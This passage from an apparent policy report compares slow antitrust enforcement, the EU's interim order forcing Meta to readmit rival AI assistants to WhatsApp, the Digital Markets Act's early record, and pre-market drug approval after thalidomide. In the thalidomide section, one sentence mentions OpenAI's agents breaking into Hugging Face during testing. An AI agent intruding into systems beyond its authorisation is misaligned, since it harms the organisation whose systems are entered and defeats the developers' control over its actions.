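Except in the last case, a remedy took about six to nine years, if one came at all. These are among the largest and hardest-fought cases, and smaller ones often settle sooner.

### Three remedies and what they changed

Netscape's web browser, Navigator, worried Microsoft because programmers might start writing software for the browser instead of for Windows. Microsoft gave its own browser away, built it into Windows and made deals that kept Navigator off new computers. According to estimates the trial judge accepted, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, six months before the government sued. In the first weeks of the trial, Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL.

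The government had tried to move faster. In December 1997 a judge ordered Microsoft, under an earlier settlement, to stop requiring computer manufacturers to take its browser with Windows 95. An appeals court overturned that order six months later. In the main case the same judge ordered the company to split in two. The appeals court overturned that order too in 2001, though it agreed that Microsoft had protected its monopoly illegally. The judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

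The eventual settlement came too late for Netscape, but it let computer manufacturers promote rival browsers and made Microsoft share technical information that other companies needed to work with Windows. Some people credit the case with giving Google room to grow, because Microsoft was under close scrutiny in those years. Others point out that Microsoft's browser had over 90% of users when the court approved the settlement, and that the web and smartphones did more to weaken Windows than the case did. Nobody can show what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

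The Google Shopping case began with a complaint from Foundem, a small British price-comparison site. Google was placing its own shopping service at the top of its search results and demoting rivals. The Commission spent several years trying to negotiate a settlement, then fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. It found that after certain demotions some rivals had lost 85% of their traffic from Google in Britain and up to 92% in Germany.

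The Commission told Google to treat rivals equally and let it decide how. Google moved its shopping service into a separate unit that must bid against competitors for places in the box of product pictures above the search results. Google says hundreds of comparison services now use the box. Its rivals object that they pay Google for the space, whereas the Google unit's bids only move money within the company. The EU later banned this kind of favouritism in its Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission has since fined Google.

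Intel's case is the longest. The chipmaker gave rebates to computer manufacturers that bought nearly all their processors from it, and paid some of them to delay or cancel products with chips from its rival AMD. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but a court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had made mistakes in testing whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the rebates. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments alone. The court cut that to about €237 million in December 2025, 25 years after AMD's complaint.

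AMD settled its private disputes with Intel sooner, in November 2009, when Intel paid it $1.25 billion and promised not to offer certain kinds of rebate. Whether the rebates did any harm is still disputed, but the court never ruled that Intel's payments to hold back AMD's products were lawful.

### When the market changes before the judgment

The US Justice Department sued Google over search two years before ChatGPT was released. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying other companies, especially Apple, to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google handled about 90% of American searches and paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021.

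Generative AI played little part in that ruling, but it dominated the hearings on remedies in spring 2025. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which he attributed to people using AI instead. Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default positions. Mehta refused both requests, partly because AI companies now had the money and technology to compete with Google.

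His six-year order bars Google from exclusive deals and requires it to share some search data with qualified competitors. It also covers Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which did not exist when the government sued, so AI broadened the remedy as well as making it milder. Critics think that Mehta let an illegal monopolist keep most of its gains because of competition that might not last. In his defence, a judge who broke up Google in 2021 would not have known that the market was about to change. Google has asked to withhold its data while the appeals continue.

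The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case against Meta because of a similar change. The agency argued that the company, then called Facebook, had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to get rid of potential competitors, and it asked a court to undo both deals. The FTC had looked at both purchases at the time and let them go ahead, so this was also enforcement after an earlier check had failed.

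Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist now, whatever it had been in the past. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. But by the time of the trial in 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos like those on TikTok. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users switched to Facebook and Instagram. Boasberg concluded that the apps compete with each other and that Meta's share of the wider market was too small to make it a monopolist.

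Under this rule, a company that illegally bought a rival becomes safer from enforcement as time passes, provided that another company eventually grows large enough to compete with it. It seems odd to reward delay in this way. But breaking up a company to end a monopoly that has already disappeared would be expensive and might achieve nothing. The FTC has appealed, so the matter remains open. TikTok's success does not show whether the purchases did harm before it arrived, and nobody knows what an independent Instagram would have become.

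### Meta shuts out rival AI assistants

In the WhatsApp case, the European Commission tried to act before the market changed. Companies can connect their systems to WhatsApp to answer customers, and several AI companies used this connection to let people chat with their assistants as if they were contacts. On 15 October 2025 Meta published new terms that banned general-purpose AI assistants from the connection from 15 January 2026, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* lists ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and the smaller assistant Luzia among those affected.

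Italy's competition authority, which had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for adding Meta AI to WhatsApp, was the first to act. It extended the case to the new terms on 25 November, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). The order came 29 days after the authority extended the case and three weeks before the ban was due to start. Ex post enforcement can come before most of the harm if a company announces its plans early enough.

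The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December and needed six months to reach the same point. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* explains that the Commission must follow largely the same steps for a temporary order as for a final decision, including access to the file, written arguments and a hearing. National authorities often have shorter procedures and legal tests that are easier to meet. Brazil's authority also acted before the Commission, issuing an order on 12 January, but a federal court soon suspended it.

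While the Commission was working on the case, Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee on 4 March and offered them a month of free access in May, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission replied in April that the fee was in effect the same as the ban. If Meta charged, say, five cents for each message an assistant sent, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's owner $30 a month, more than many people pay for a chatbot subscription. The quick Italian order didn't prevent this problem either, since Meta complied by introducing a pricing scheme.

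On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the fine could reach about $20 billion and the daily penalties about $27 million.

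ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July in the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. It had been unavailable there for almost exactly six months. The order restored access, but OpenAI could not recover the conversations it had missed in that time.

### The test for an interim order

EU law allows such temporary orders, called interim measures, only if the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and the case is urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Harm to one competitor is not enough, so OpenAI's lost business would count only as part of the harm to the market as a whole.

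On the first condition, the Commission found that WhatsApp had probably been dominant among messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe, in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, attributes this finding to WhatsApp's large number of users, who find it hard to leave because the people they write to are there too. The Commission also had to show an abuse. A dominant company normally has to let competitors use what it has built only if they cannot do without it. But Meta had already opened WhatsApp to other companies and then withdrawn access, which Steptoe considers easier to prove as an abuse.

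A 2025 judgment against Google by the EU's highest court helped the Commission here. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars run on Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing one of them access can be illegal even if the platform is not indispensable. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that Meta's terms probably break the law for this reason alone. Steptoe is more cautious and expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp or just find it attractive.

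The evidence for urgency mostly concerned how this kind of market works. People are only now choosing their AI assistants, and an assistant with more users collects more data to improve with. The Italian authority called the current chance to train models on such data "unrepeatable". In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, warned that without an order the market "could have tipped" by the end of the investigation. A market tips when one service has so many users that newcomers can no longer catch up.

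This forecast is plausible but unconfirmed. Neither Ribera's remarks nor the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports how many people used rival assistants through WhatsApp, or how many stopped when Meta shut them out. WhatsApp users could also still open ChatGPT's own app. An authority that waits for clear evidence of tipping will probably be too late to prevent it, which is why the law requires only a risk.

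Suppose an illegal ban does €400 million of damage a year that the final decision cannot repair, and a mistaken order costs Meta €100 million a year. The order is then worthwhile if the chance that Meta broke the law is above 20%. If the final decision could repair three quarters of the damage, only €100 million a year would be irreparable, and the chance would have to be above 50%. Irreparable harm therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, much as it does in the case for requiring advance approval of dangerous products.

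### Meta's objections and the appeal

Meta said in June that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint about fairness is reasonable, since a small shop may pay for some of its WhatsApp messages while OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Commission answers that rival assistants had free access, alongside Meta's own, until Meta's new terms shut them out. Ribera also said that half of the companies that complained were American, so the case was not simply about protecting European ones.

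The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that its rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access. The first argument matters most for the future of the case because it bears on both the alleged abuse and the urgency. If assistants can easily reach people in other ways, losing WhatsApp will not tip the market.

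Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal does not suspend an order by itself, so a company has to ask the court separately for a suspension. The Commission's last serious attempt to use interim measures against a determined opponent was in 2001, when it ordered IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicines, to let competitors license its way of dividing Germany into sales districts. The court suspended the order within months because it doubted both the legal case and the claim that the harm was irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew it.

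The Commission did not use the power again until 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain exclusivity terms in its contracts with makers of television boxes and modems. The order came less than four months after the investigation began. Broadcom offered commitments, and the Commission closed the case a year later, far sooner than any of the long cases. Still, these are only three orders in 25 years, and the Commission presumably chose cases it expected to win, so they are weak evidence of how interim measures would work if authorities used them often.

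### What slow cases are good for

Long cases give courts time to catch mistakes. The Commission's original case against Intel's rebates failed under close economic scrutiny, and the appeals court in Microsoft found that the trial judge had ordered a break-up without a proper hearing on remedies. If authorities could have imposed permanent remedies quickly and without court review, both errors would have stood. Companies would also have reason to avoid legal conduct, such as cutting prices.

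But much of the delay had little to do with testing evidence. In Google Shopping, the Commission and Google spent years on settlement talks that failed. Appeals took another seven years, during which Google was already complying with the Commission's order. A court can test the evidence after a remedy has started, as long as the remedy can be reversed if the company wins. An order on access to WhatsApp is easier to reverse than a break-up. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. If Meta wins, it can start charging again, though it will have lost the fees in the meantime.

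The other defence of slow enforcement is that markets sometimes correct themselves. TikTok did more to challenge Meta than the FTC did in five years, and AI companies have put more pressure on Google than any traditional search engine had for a long time. An authority that acts early may punish a company for a position that was about to disappear anyway. In FTC v. Meta, though, the correction came most of a decade after Facebook bought Instagram, and it came from a new company, so it did not help the firms that had failed in the meantime.

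New companies can restore competition only if they can reach customers. Mehta relied partly on AI companies to compete with Google, and he barred exclusive deals for Gemini so that Google could not shut them out as it had other search engines. A few weeks later, Meta announced that it would remove those companies from WhatsApp, the most popular messaging app in Europe. If authorities had treated this like the older cases, a binding remedy might have arrived between 2031 and 2034.

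Speed also depends on what an authority has to prove. In the Google case, the judge had to define a market, find a monopoly, decide whether the conduct was illegal and then choose a remedy, while the companies changed what they were selling. For an interim order, the Commission needs only a good initial case and a real danger of lasting harm. The drawback is that the Commission has to predict where the market is going and will sometimes be wrong. The General Court's judgment on Meta's appeal will show how much prediction the court accepts. Ribera has said that the Commission will use the power again in similar circumstances, but it did not use it for 18 years after its defeat over IMS Health.

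## Do rules written in advance hold up? The Digital Markets Act

An interim order can arrive within months, but only after a company has acted and an authority has built a case against it. The EU's Digital Markets Act instead sets out in advance what the largest platform companies must and must not do, and they have to obey from a fixed date, whether or not anyone has shown that they did harm. The European Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, having concluded that antitrust cases alone could not keep digital markets open. Because the Act still targets unfair competition, it is evidence about rules for fast-moving companies but much weaker evidence about rules for dangerous products.

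### How the Act works

The Commission first designates the companies the Act covers, called gatekeepers. A company qualifies if its sales in the EU reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or if its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a service in one of the Act's categories, such as search engines, app stores, social networks or operating systems, and that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years. These thresholds replace the argument over market definition that the FTC lost against Meta.

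A company above the thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), companies had made 15 such objections by April 2026. The Commission accepted seven outright, including those for Gmail and Outlook.com, which it accepted because email runs on open standards. It rejected three and investigated the other five further. It can also designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation, as it did with the iPad's operating system in April 2024.

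A gatekeeper has six months to comply with about twenty duties. It may not combine people's personal data across its services without their consent, rank its own services above similar ones from rivals, or use the private data of the shops on its marketplace to compete with them. It must let people remove pre-installed apps and let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

Some of these duties need a lot of technical detail, such as how an iPhone should connect to another company's watch. In a specification proceeding, the Commission has six months to spell out what the gatekeeper must do, without accusing it of breaking the law. In March 2025 the Commission used this procedure to make Apple open nine features to other companies' devices. Gatekeepers often complain that the duties are unclear, but by April 2026 none had asked for one of these proceedings.

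If discussions fail, the Commission can open a non-compliance case, order the company to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Act has no approval step, so the company's own interpretation of the duty stays in place while the Commission delays.

### Seven cases in two years

The Act entered into force in November 2022. The Commission designated the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and their duties began on 7 March 2024, a little over three years after the proposal. The long antitrust cases took about twice as long to produce a single remedy, while the Act covers many practices at once.

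When the European Commission published its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) in April, seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) had 23 designated services between them. The Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases. The table includes the two it decided in July.

| Company | Conduct at issue | Opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Restricting how developers point customers to cheaper offers | March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 |
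| Meta | Making users accept data combination or pay | March 2024 | €200 million fine, April 2025 |
| Apple | Design of its browser choice screen and default settings | March 2024 | Closed after changes, April 2025 |
| Google | Favouring its own services in search | March 2024 | €460 million fine, July 2026 |
| Google | Restricting how developers point customers to cheaper offers | March 2024 | €430 million fine, July 2026 |
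| Apple | Terms for rival app stores | June 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, April 2025; open in April 2026 |
| Google | Demoting news publishers in search | November 2025 | Open in April 2026 |

Apple and Meta received the first fines under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). Those fines and Google's are all far below the maximum. Google's two fines total about $1 billion, a quarter of 1% of the roughly $400 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, had in 2025. The accompanying orders probably matter more, because Google must change its conduct within 60 days or face further penalties.

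The Commission also has to enforce the Act against foreign companies backed by a powerful government. It fined Google while President Trump was threatening to retaliate (McNeil, 2026, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*). Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether such threats reduced the fines or delayed the decisions.

Users may also not notice a difference until months after a decision. Meta's duty to offer a real choice about personal data began in March 2024. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes Meta's model, in which users of Facebook and Instagram either agreed to the combination of their data or paid a monthly subscription. The Commission fined Meta 13 months after the duty began. At the end of January 2026, almost 23 months after the duty began, Meta started to offer a third option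 with less personalised advertising.

### Browsers, data and app stores

The best evidence of the Act's effects concerns web browsers. Since March 2024, the Act has required iPhones and Android phones in the EU to show a choice screen, a list of browsers to pick from. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of weekly Firefox users in the 27 EU countries with the number in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. If Firefox use would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups, the choice screens caused any gap that opened after March 2024.

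From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would have been without the rule, but only 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the browser choice screen to everyone who opened Safari on updated software, while Google showed it mainly on new phones. To estimate the effect on Android users who saw the screen, Akesson and colleagues use a survey in which 36% of smartphone owners planned to buy a new phone within a year. If all of these buyers saw the screen, the 12% average implies a rise of about 33% among them. If Samsung buyers, about half of the total, did not see it, the rise would be about 68% among those who did.

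The design of the choice screen seems to have mattered too. The first version on the iPhone had a "Not Now" button, which Apple removed in December 2024 while the Commission was investigating the screen. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox's gain on Apple devices was about 59% that month and about 98% three months later. Other things may have changed at the same time, but this investigation, which ended without a fine, may have done more for users than some that ended with one.

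Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the study's seven authors. The study covers only Firefox, so it cannot show how much market share the dominant browsers lost. A separate paper, *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025), estimates that the Act reduced Google Search's share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%.

The two results are compatible. If one iPhone user in a hundred had Firefox before, doubling that number takes only one more user in a hundred away from other browsers. Vasquez Duque thinks most people keep Google because they prefer it. That is plausible for search, but his figures for Chrome may understate the effect of the choice screens, since few Android users had seen one when he wrote in 2025. On the iPhone, the choices include Chrome, so the rule can send users to Google.

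According to Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later*, people have picked Firefox on a choice screen six million times. In Akesson and colleagues' data, Firefox averaged 4.8 million daily users on phones and tablets in the EU, and the long-run gain was 26%, or roughly a million people. Evidently, many of the people who picked Firefox either do not use it every day or were already using it.

Vasquez Duque contrasts choice screens with a rule in Turkey that barred Google from requiring or paying phone makers to install its search engine exclusively. Huawei, whose phones were popular there, made the Russian search engine Yandex its default, and about 10% of the market moved to Yandex. Restricting agreements between companies can therefore shift more users than asking each user to choose.

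The evidence on data is thinner. The European Commission reports that more than 45% of some gatekeepers' users refuse to let the company combine their data, and up to 90% do in some situations. This is a large change, since most of these people previously had no such choice. But only "thousands" of people, in a union of 450 million, are using the new tools for moving their data to another service, and about 40 outside companies have connected to them. Google also had to offer rival search engines some of its search data, but there has been no meaningful uptake.

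Before the Act, Apple's App Store was the only source of ordinary apps for the iPhone. At least five other stores have since opened, but the Commission says public figures on their use are hard to obtain. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and has fought Apple in court for years, reported that 65% of the people who tried to install its store gave up partway through, and that this fell to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. Apple made that change during an investigation, more than a year after the duty to allow other stores began, so the rule largely failed to open the market during that year.

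### Products that arrived late

Companies have also released products later in Europe than elsewhere. Meta opened its social network Threads to EU users in December 2023, five months after its American launch. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its AI features, from the EU because of the Act. The features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reached the first EU countries in March 2025, ten months after their American launch.

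These dates show delays, but not how much of each delay the Act caused. Complying with privacy law and translating a product also take time, and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it. Still, the Act probably caused some of the delay. Even without an approval step, a law can delay a product if the company waits until it knows what the law requires. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of published questions and answers, acknowledges only that services may work together less smoothly than before, and predicts that the inconvenience will fade.

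Some businesses say they have lost customers because of the Act. When Google removed links to its own travel and shopping services, it gave more space to comparison sites. Trade associations told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40–50% of their unpaid traffic from Google and that small hotels had lost 20–30% of their visits or direct sales. These are the associations' own figures, and the Act's effect is hard to separate from that of Google's other changes to its results pages. The complaint is plausible, because a hotel that loses its place in the results may have to pay a booking site commission to get the same guest. Some of the sites that gained, such as Booking.com, belong to gatekeepers themselves.

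Rival comparison services did not always gain either. Akesson and colleagues cite a study by Pape and Rossi that found little evidence that Google's changes to map results brought extra traffic to competing maps.

### The same conduct under two laws

The Commission has pursued Google under both antitrust law and the Act for favouring its own services in search, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two.

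| | Antitrust law (Google Shopping) | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Formal case opened | November 2010 | March 2024 |
| Decision | June 2017 | July 2026 |
| Time taken | 79 months | 28 months |
| Services covered | Shopping | Shopping, hotels, transport, sport and others |
| Fine | €2.42 billion | €460 million |

The case under the Act took about a third of the time and covered more services. Two cases against Apple allow a similar comparison. The Commission took almost 45 months, from June 2020 to March 2024, to fine the company under antitrust law for stopping music apps from telling customers about cheaper subscriptions. It took 13 months to reach a decision under the Act on a similar restriction.

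But in both pairs the second case benefited from the first. The Commission had spent years learning how Google's results pages work, and the Act's ban on self-preferencing turned the theory of the Shopping case into a general rule. Google also lost its last appeal in that case during the new investigation. A case about unfamiliar conduct would probably take longer.

The comparison also depends on the starting date. The decision against Google came 67 months after the Act was proposed, not much less than the 79 months the Shopping case took. Not all of the 67 months should be attributed to one case, because the EU had to pass the law only once and the Commission can use it again. But a government without such a law should expect to wait for the legislation as well as the enforcement.

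The Commission also had less to prove. In the Shopping case it had to show that Google dominated the market and that its conduct was capable of harming competition. Under the Act, designation replaces proof of dominance, and the list of duties replaces proof that the conduct could harm competition. Skipping these questions saves time, but they sometimes protect a company from a mistaken decision. The annulled fine against Intel suggests that such mistakes happen. Under the Act, a map at the top of a restaurant search may be convenient for almost everyone, but the Commission does not have to weigh that before it finds a breach.

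Neither decision settled the matter when it was issued. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google was already testing changes to its results when it was fined, and it was still discussing with the Commission whether some of those changes went far enough. Google can also appeal. Foundem first complained in 2009, and almost seventeen years later the Commission still found that Google was favouring its own shopping results.

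On the other hand, the 28 months leave out what the Act achieved without a decision. Google removed some links to its own maps, shopping and flight services to comply with the Act before the Commission had found any breach. Under antitrust law, it made its main changes only after the 2017 order. The advantage of a rule that applies in advance is that a company may obey it without a case.

### Rules written before ChatGPT

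OpenAI released ChatGPT 29 days after the Act entered into force. The Act's categories include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but none plainly describes a general-purpose chatbot. By the April 2026 review, the Commission had not designated any AI assistant. It said that no company had notified it of a virtual assistant above the thresholds, and that it was still considering whether some AI services belonged in that category.

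The three-year test is part of the problem. A chatbot that first reached 45 million EU users in 2024 would have to stay above that number in 2025 and 2026, so the Commission could not designate it on numbers alone until 2027. With another six months to comply, its first duties might begin five years after ChatGPT appeared. The test is meant to spare companies whose success is brief, which is sensible in a stable market. But where one service may come to dominate within a year or two, it delays the rules until they are least useful. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation asked for a shorter period for this reason.

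The Digital Services Act, a related law the EU passed in the same year, shows how much the period for counting users matters. It deals with illegal content and risks to the public, and it counts users over six months instead of three years. On 31 August 2026 the Commission put ChatGPT's search function under the law's strictest duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, give its EU audience as 159.1 million, more than three times the 45 million threshold in both laws. They conclude that the Digital Services Act can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

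The Digital Markets Act is more flexible than its thresholds suggest. The Commission can designate a company after an investigation even if it falls below the thresholds, and it can give a company that is about to become dominant a shorter list of duties. By April 2026 it had never used the second power, which seems well suited to AI assistants.

Existing duties do apply to AI inside a designated service. Microsoft now lets people reassign the keyboard button that opens its Copilot assistant. The Commission has discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data applies to training AI models. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android as its own Gemini, and how it must share search data with competitors, possibly including chatbots. When the Commission fined Google in July, they were still discussing how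 the decision applied to AI Overviews.

WhatsApp shows the limits of listing duties in advance. Meta was already a gatekeeper, and WhatsApp was a designated service with a duty to connect to rival messaging apps. But nothing on the list clearly stopped Meta from excluding rival AI assistants, so the Commission had to rely on antitrust law and its interim order. The Commission says it may rely on competition law for new practices. Legislators in 2020 could hardly have listed a practice involving products that nobody was selling yet. Antitrust law needs no update to cover such a practice because it prohibits abuse in general terms.

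The Digital Markets Act covered cloud computing from the beginning, but Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure, the two largest providers in the EU, did not meet its numerical thresholds, perhaps because businesses and not individuals buy their services. The European Commission opened investigations into both on 18 November 2025 and designated them on 8 December 2026, according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. They have until June 2027 to comply, about 19 months after the investigations began. The Commission found that they had led the market for nearly two decades, so most of the delay came before anyone used the Act on them.

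In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the existing duties suit cloud services, and it must report by May 2027. Amazon and Microsoft may therefore have to comply with the duties within weeks of learning whether the Commission thinks they are suitable. Changing the duties would take longer. The Commission can update them through secondary legislation, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add a new category of service, such as AI models.

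### Duties for one firm at a time

Britain chose a different design in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity after an investigation that normally lasts up to nine months. It then writes duties for that company alone. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google for search, and to both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

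Tailored duties can follow a company's conduct more closely. The CMA's decision on Google covers AI Overviews but leaves out the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 it proposed a duty to let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries, a problem that the EU's list of duties does not mention. If the CMA had given Meta strategic market status for messaging, it could have written a rule about AI assistants on WhatsApp after a consultation, without going back to Parliament.

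The British system is slower to start. A company has no duties when it receives the status, because the CMA has to design and consult on each one. When the CMA made its first proposals for Google, the EU's duties had applied for almost two years. A regulator with this much discretion also spends more time arguing with companies, each of which can claim that its case is different. The EU's list reduces these early arguments but needs more correction later.

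### The Commission as its own examiner

The Commission's official review concluded that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. Because the Commission also proposed the Act and enforces it, a sceptic would expect that conclusion whatever the Act's effects. The review also relies heavily on reports from companies that benefit from the Act. Its evidence on browsers includes a press release from Opera, a browser maker, about a rise in new users, published eleven days after the duty began. The review does not compare the EU with other countries, so it cannot separate the Act's effect from changes happening everywhere.

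The Commission's treatment of costs is weaker still. It acknowledges that gatekeepers have to pay for compliance but does not say how much, and it does not estimate how much users lose when features are delayed. It asserts that antitrust cases would have taken longer and cost more to achieve the same results. The paired cases support the claim about speed, but for the claim about expense the Commission cites its own 2020 impact assessment, which it wrote to justify the proposal.

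Its defenders can reply that the Act requires the Commission to carry out the review, and that the Commission published much unflattering material. It reported that Google's search data offer had failed, and that Google had released nothing in response to 57 requests from developers for access to Android's features, while Apple had acted on 22 requests. Many of the critics are gatekeepers with billions at stake, so they are no more neutral than Opera or Mozilla. The courts also check the Commission's legal decisions. In 2024, the EU's General Court upheld the designation of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Apple and Meta have appealed against their fines.

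Some of the benefits are also hard to measure, because prevented harm leaves no victims to count. The Commission says it has evidence that gatekeepers dropped practices because they knew it was watching. Preventing harm in this way is the main purpose of a rule written in advance. But the Commission has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

Determining whether the Act works would take an independent evaluator who chose the measures and the comparison countries before the duties began. Courts cannot settle this, because they rule on whether the Commission applied the Act correctly. The Commission missed the chance to set up such an evaluation in 2024, but says it may develop a framework for a more structured assessment. The next review is due in 2029. Researchers could start sooner with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, whose duties do not begin until June 2027,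 by recording now what it costs a European company to switch providers.

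## Can a regulator judge safety before use? Drugs, medical devices, aircraft and reactors

The Digital Markets Act has no approval step, but new drugs, airliners, nuclear reactors and many medical devices need a regulator's permission. American agencies have been granting or refusing that permission for decades, and their records show how well officials can judge a product before people rely on it.

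A regulator can make a false approval, which lets a dangerous or useless product through, or a false refusal, which keeps out or delays a good one. False approvals are much easier to count, because doctors can identify the victims of a harmful drug, while nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier.

| Product | What the regulator examines | Length of the review | A danger that emerged later |
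|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Trials on patients | About a year | Heart attacks from the painkiller Vioxx |
| AI medical device | Usually its similarity to an older device | A few months | Diagnostic errors that led to recalls |
| Airliner | Calculations, ground tests and test flights | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | Software that pushed the nose down |
| Reactor | Design, site, company and staff | Almost four years for the Vogtle plant in Georgia | A corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio |

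These times leave out the work that comes before an application, which for a drug usually means years of trials.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1937 an untested American medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress made companies send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, so delay by the agency helped the company.

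In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, the newly hired medical officer who reviewed the application, kept replying that the evidence was inadequate, despite company pressure on her and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961 foreign officials had linked the drug to severe deformities in newborns. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with these deformities. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 cases in the United States.

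Thalidomide caused several thousand cases of birth deformities in West Germany, and the United States had more than three times as many people. If the drug had sold as well there, it would probably have caused around ten thousand. This is the strongest evidence that an approval system has prevented harm. Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was waiting for more data on long-term use and had not foreseen the deformities when countries that had approved the drug discovered the danger. A regulator can't learn from other countries' experience if a product goes on sale everywhere at once.

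The libertarian Cato Institute argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, and quotes two drug researchers who think that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept it off the market. They may be right, since the drug seldom causes deformities in rats or mice, the usual test animals. The delay was still just as beneficial, because a regulator can prevent harm by being slow even if its tests would have missed the danger.

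The American cases came from a gap in the law. Merrell had given the drug to about 20,000 patients as an experiment, and nobody supervised such experiments. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 doctors received over 2.5 million tablets, that 624 of the patients were pregnant, and that the doctors had no legal duty to tell patients the drug was experimental. The harm happened during testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

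Congress closed the gap in 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's permission, and in most cases the subjects' consent, before testing a drug on people. They also had to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it, so a delay at the agency now kept the drug off the market. After approval, they had to report side effects.

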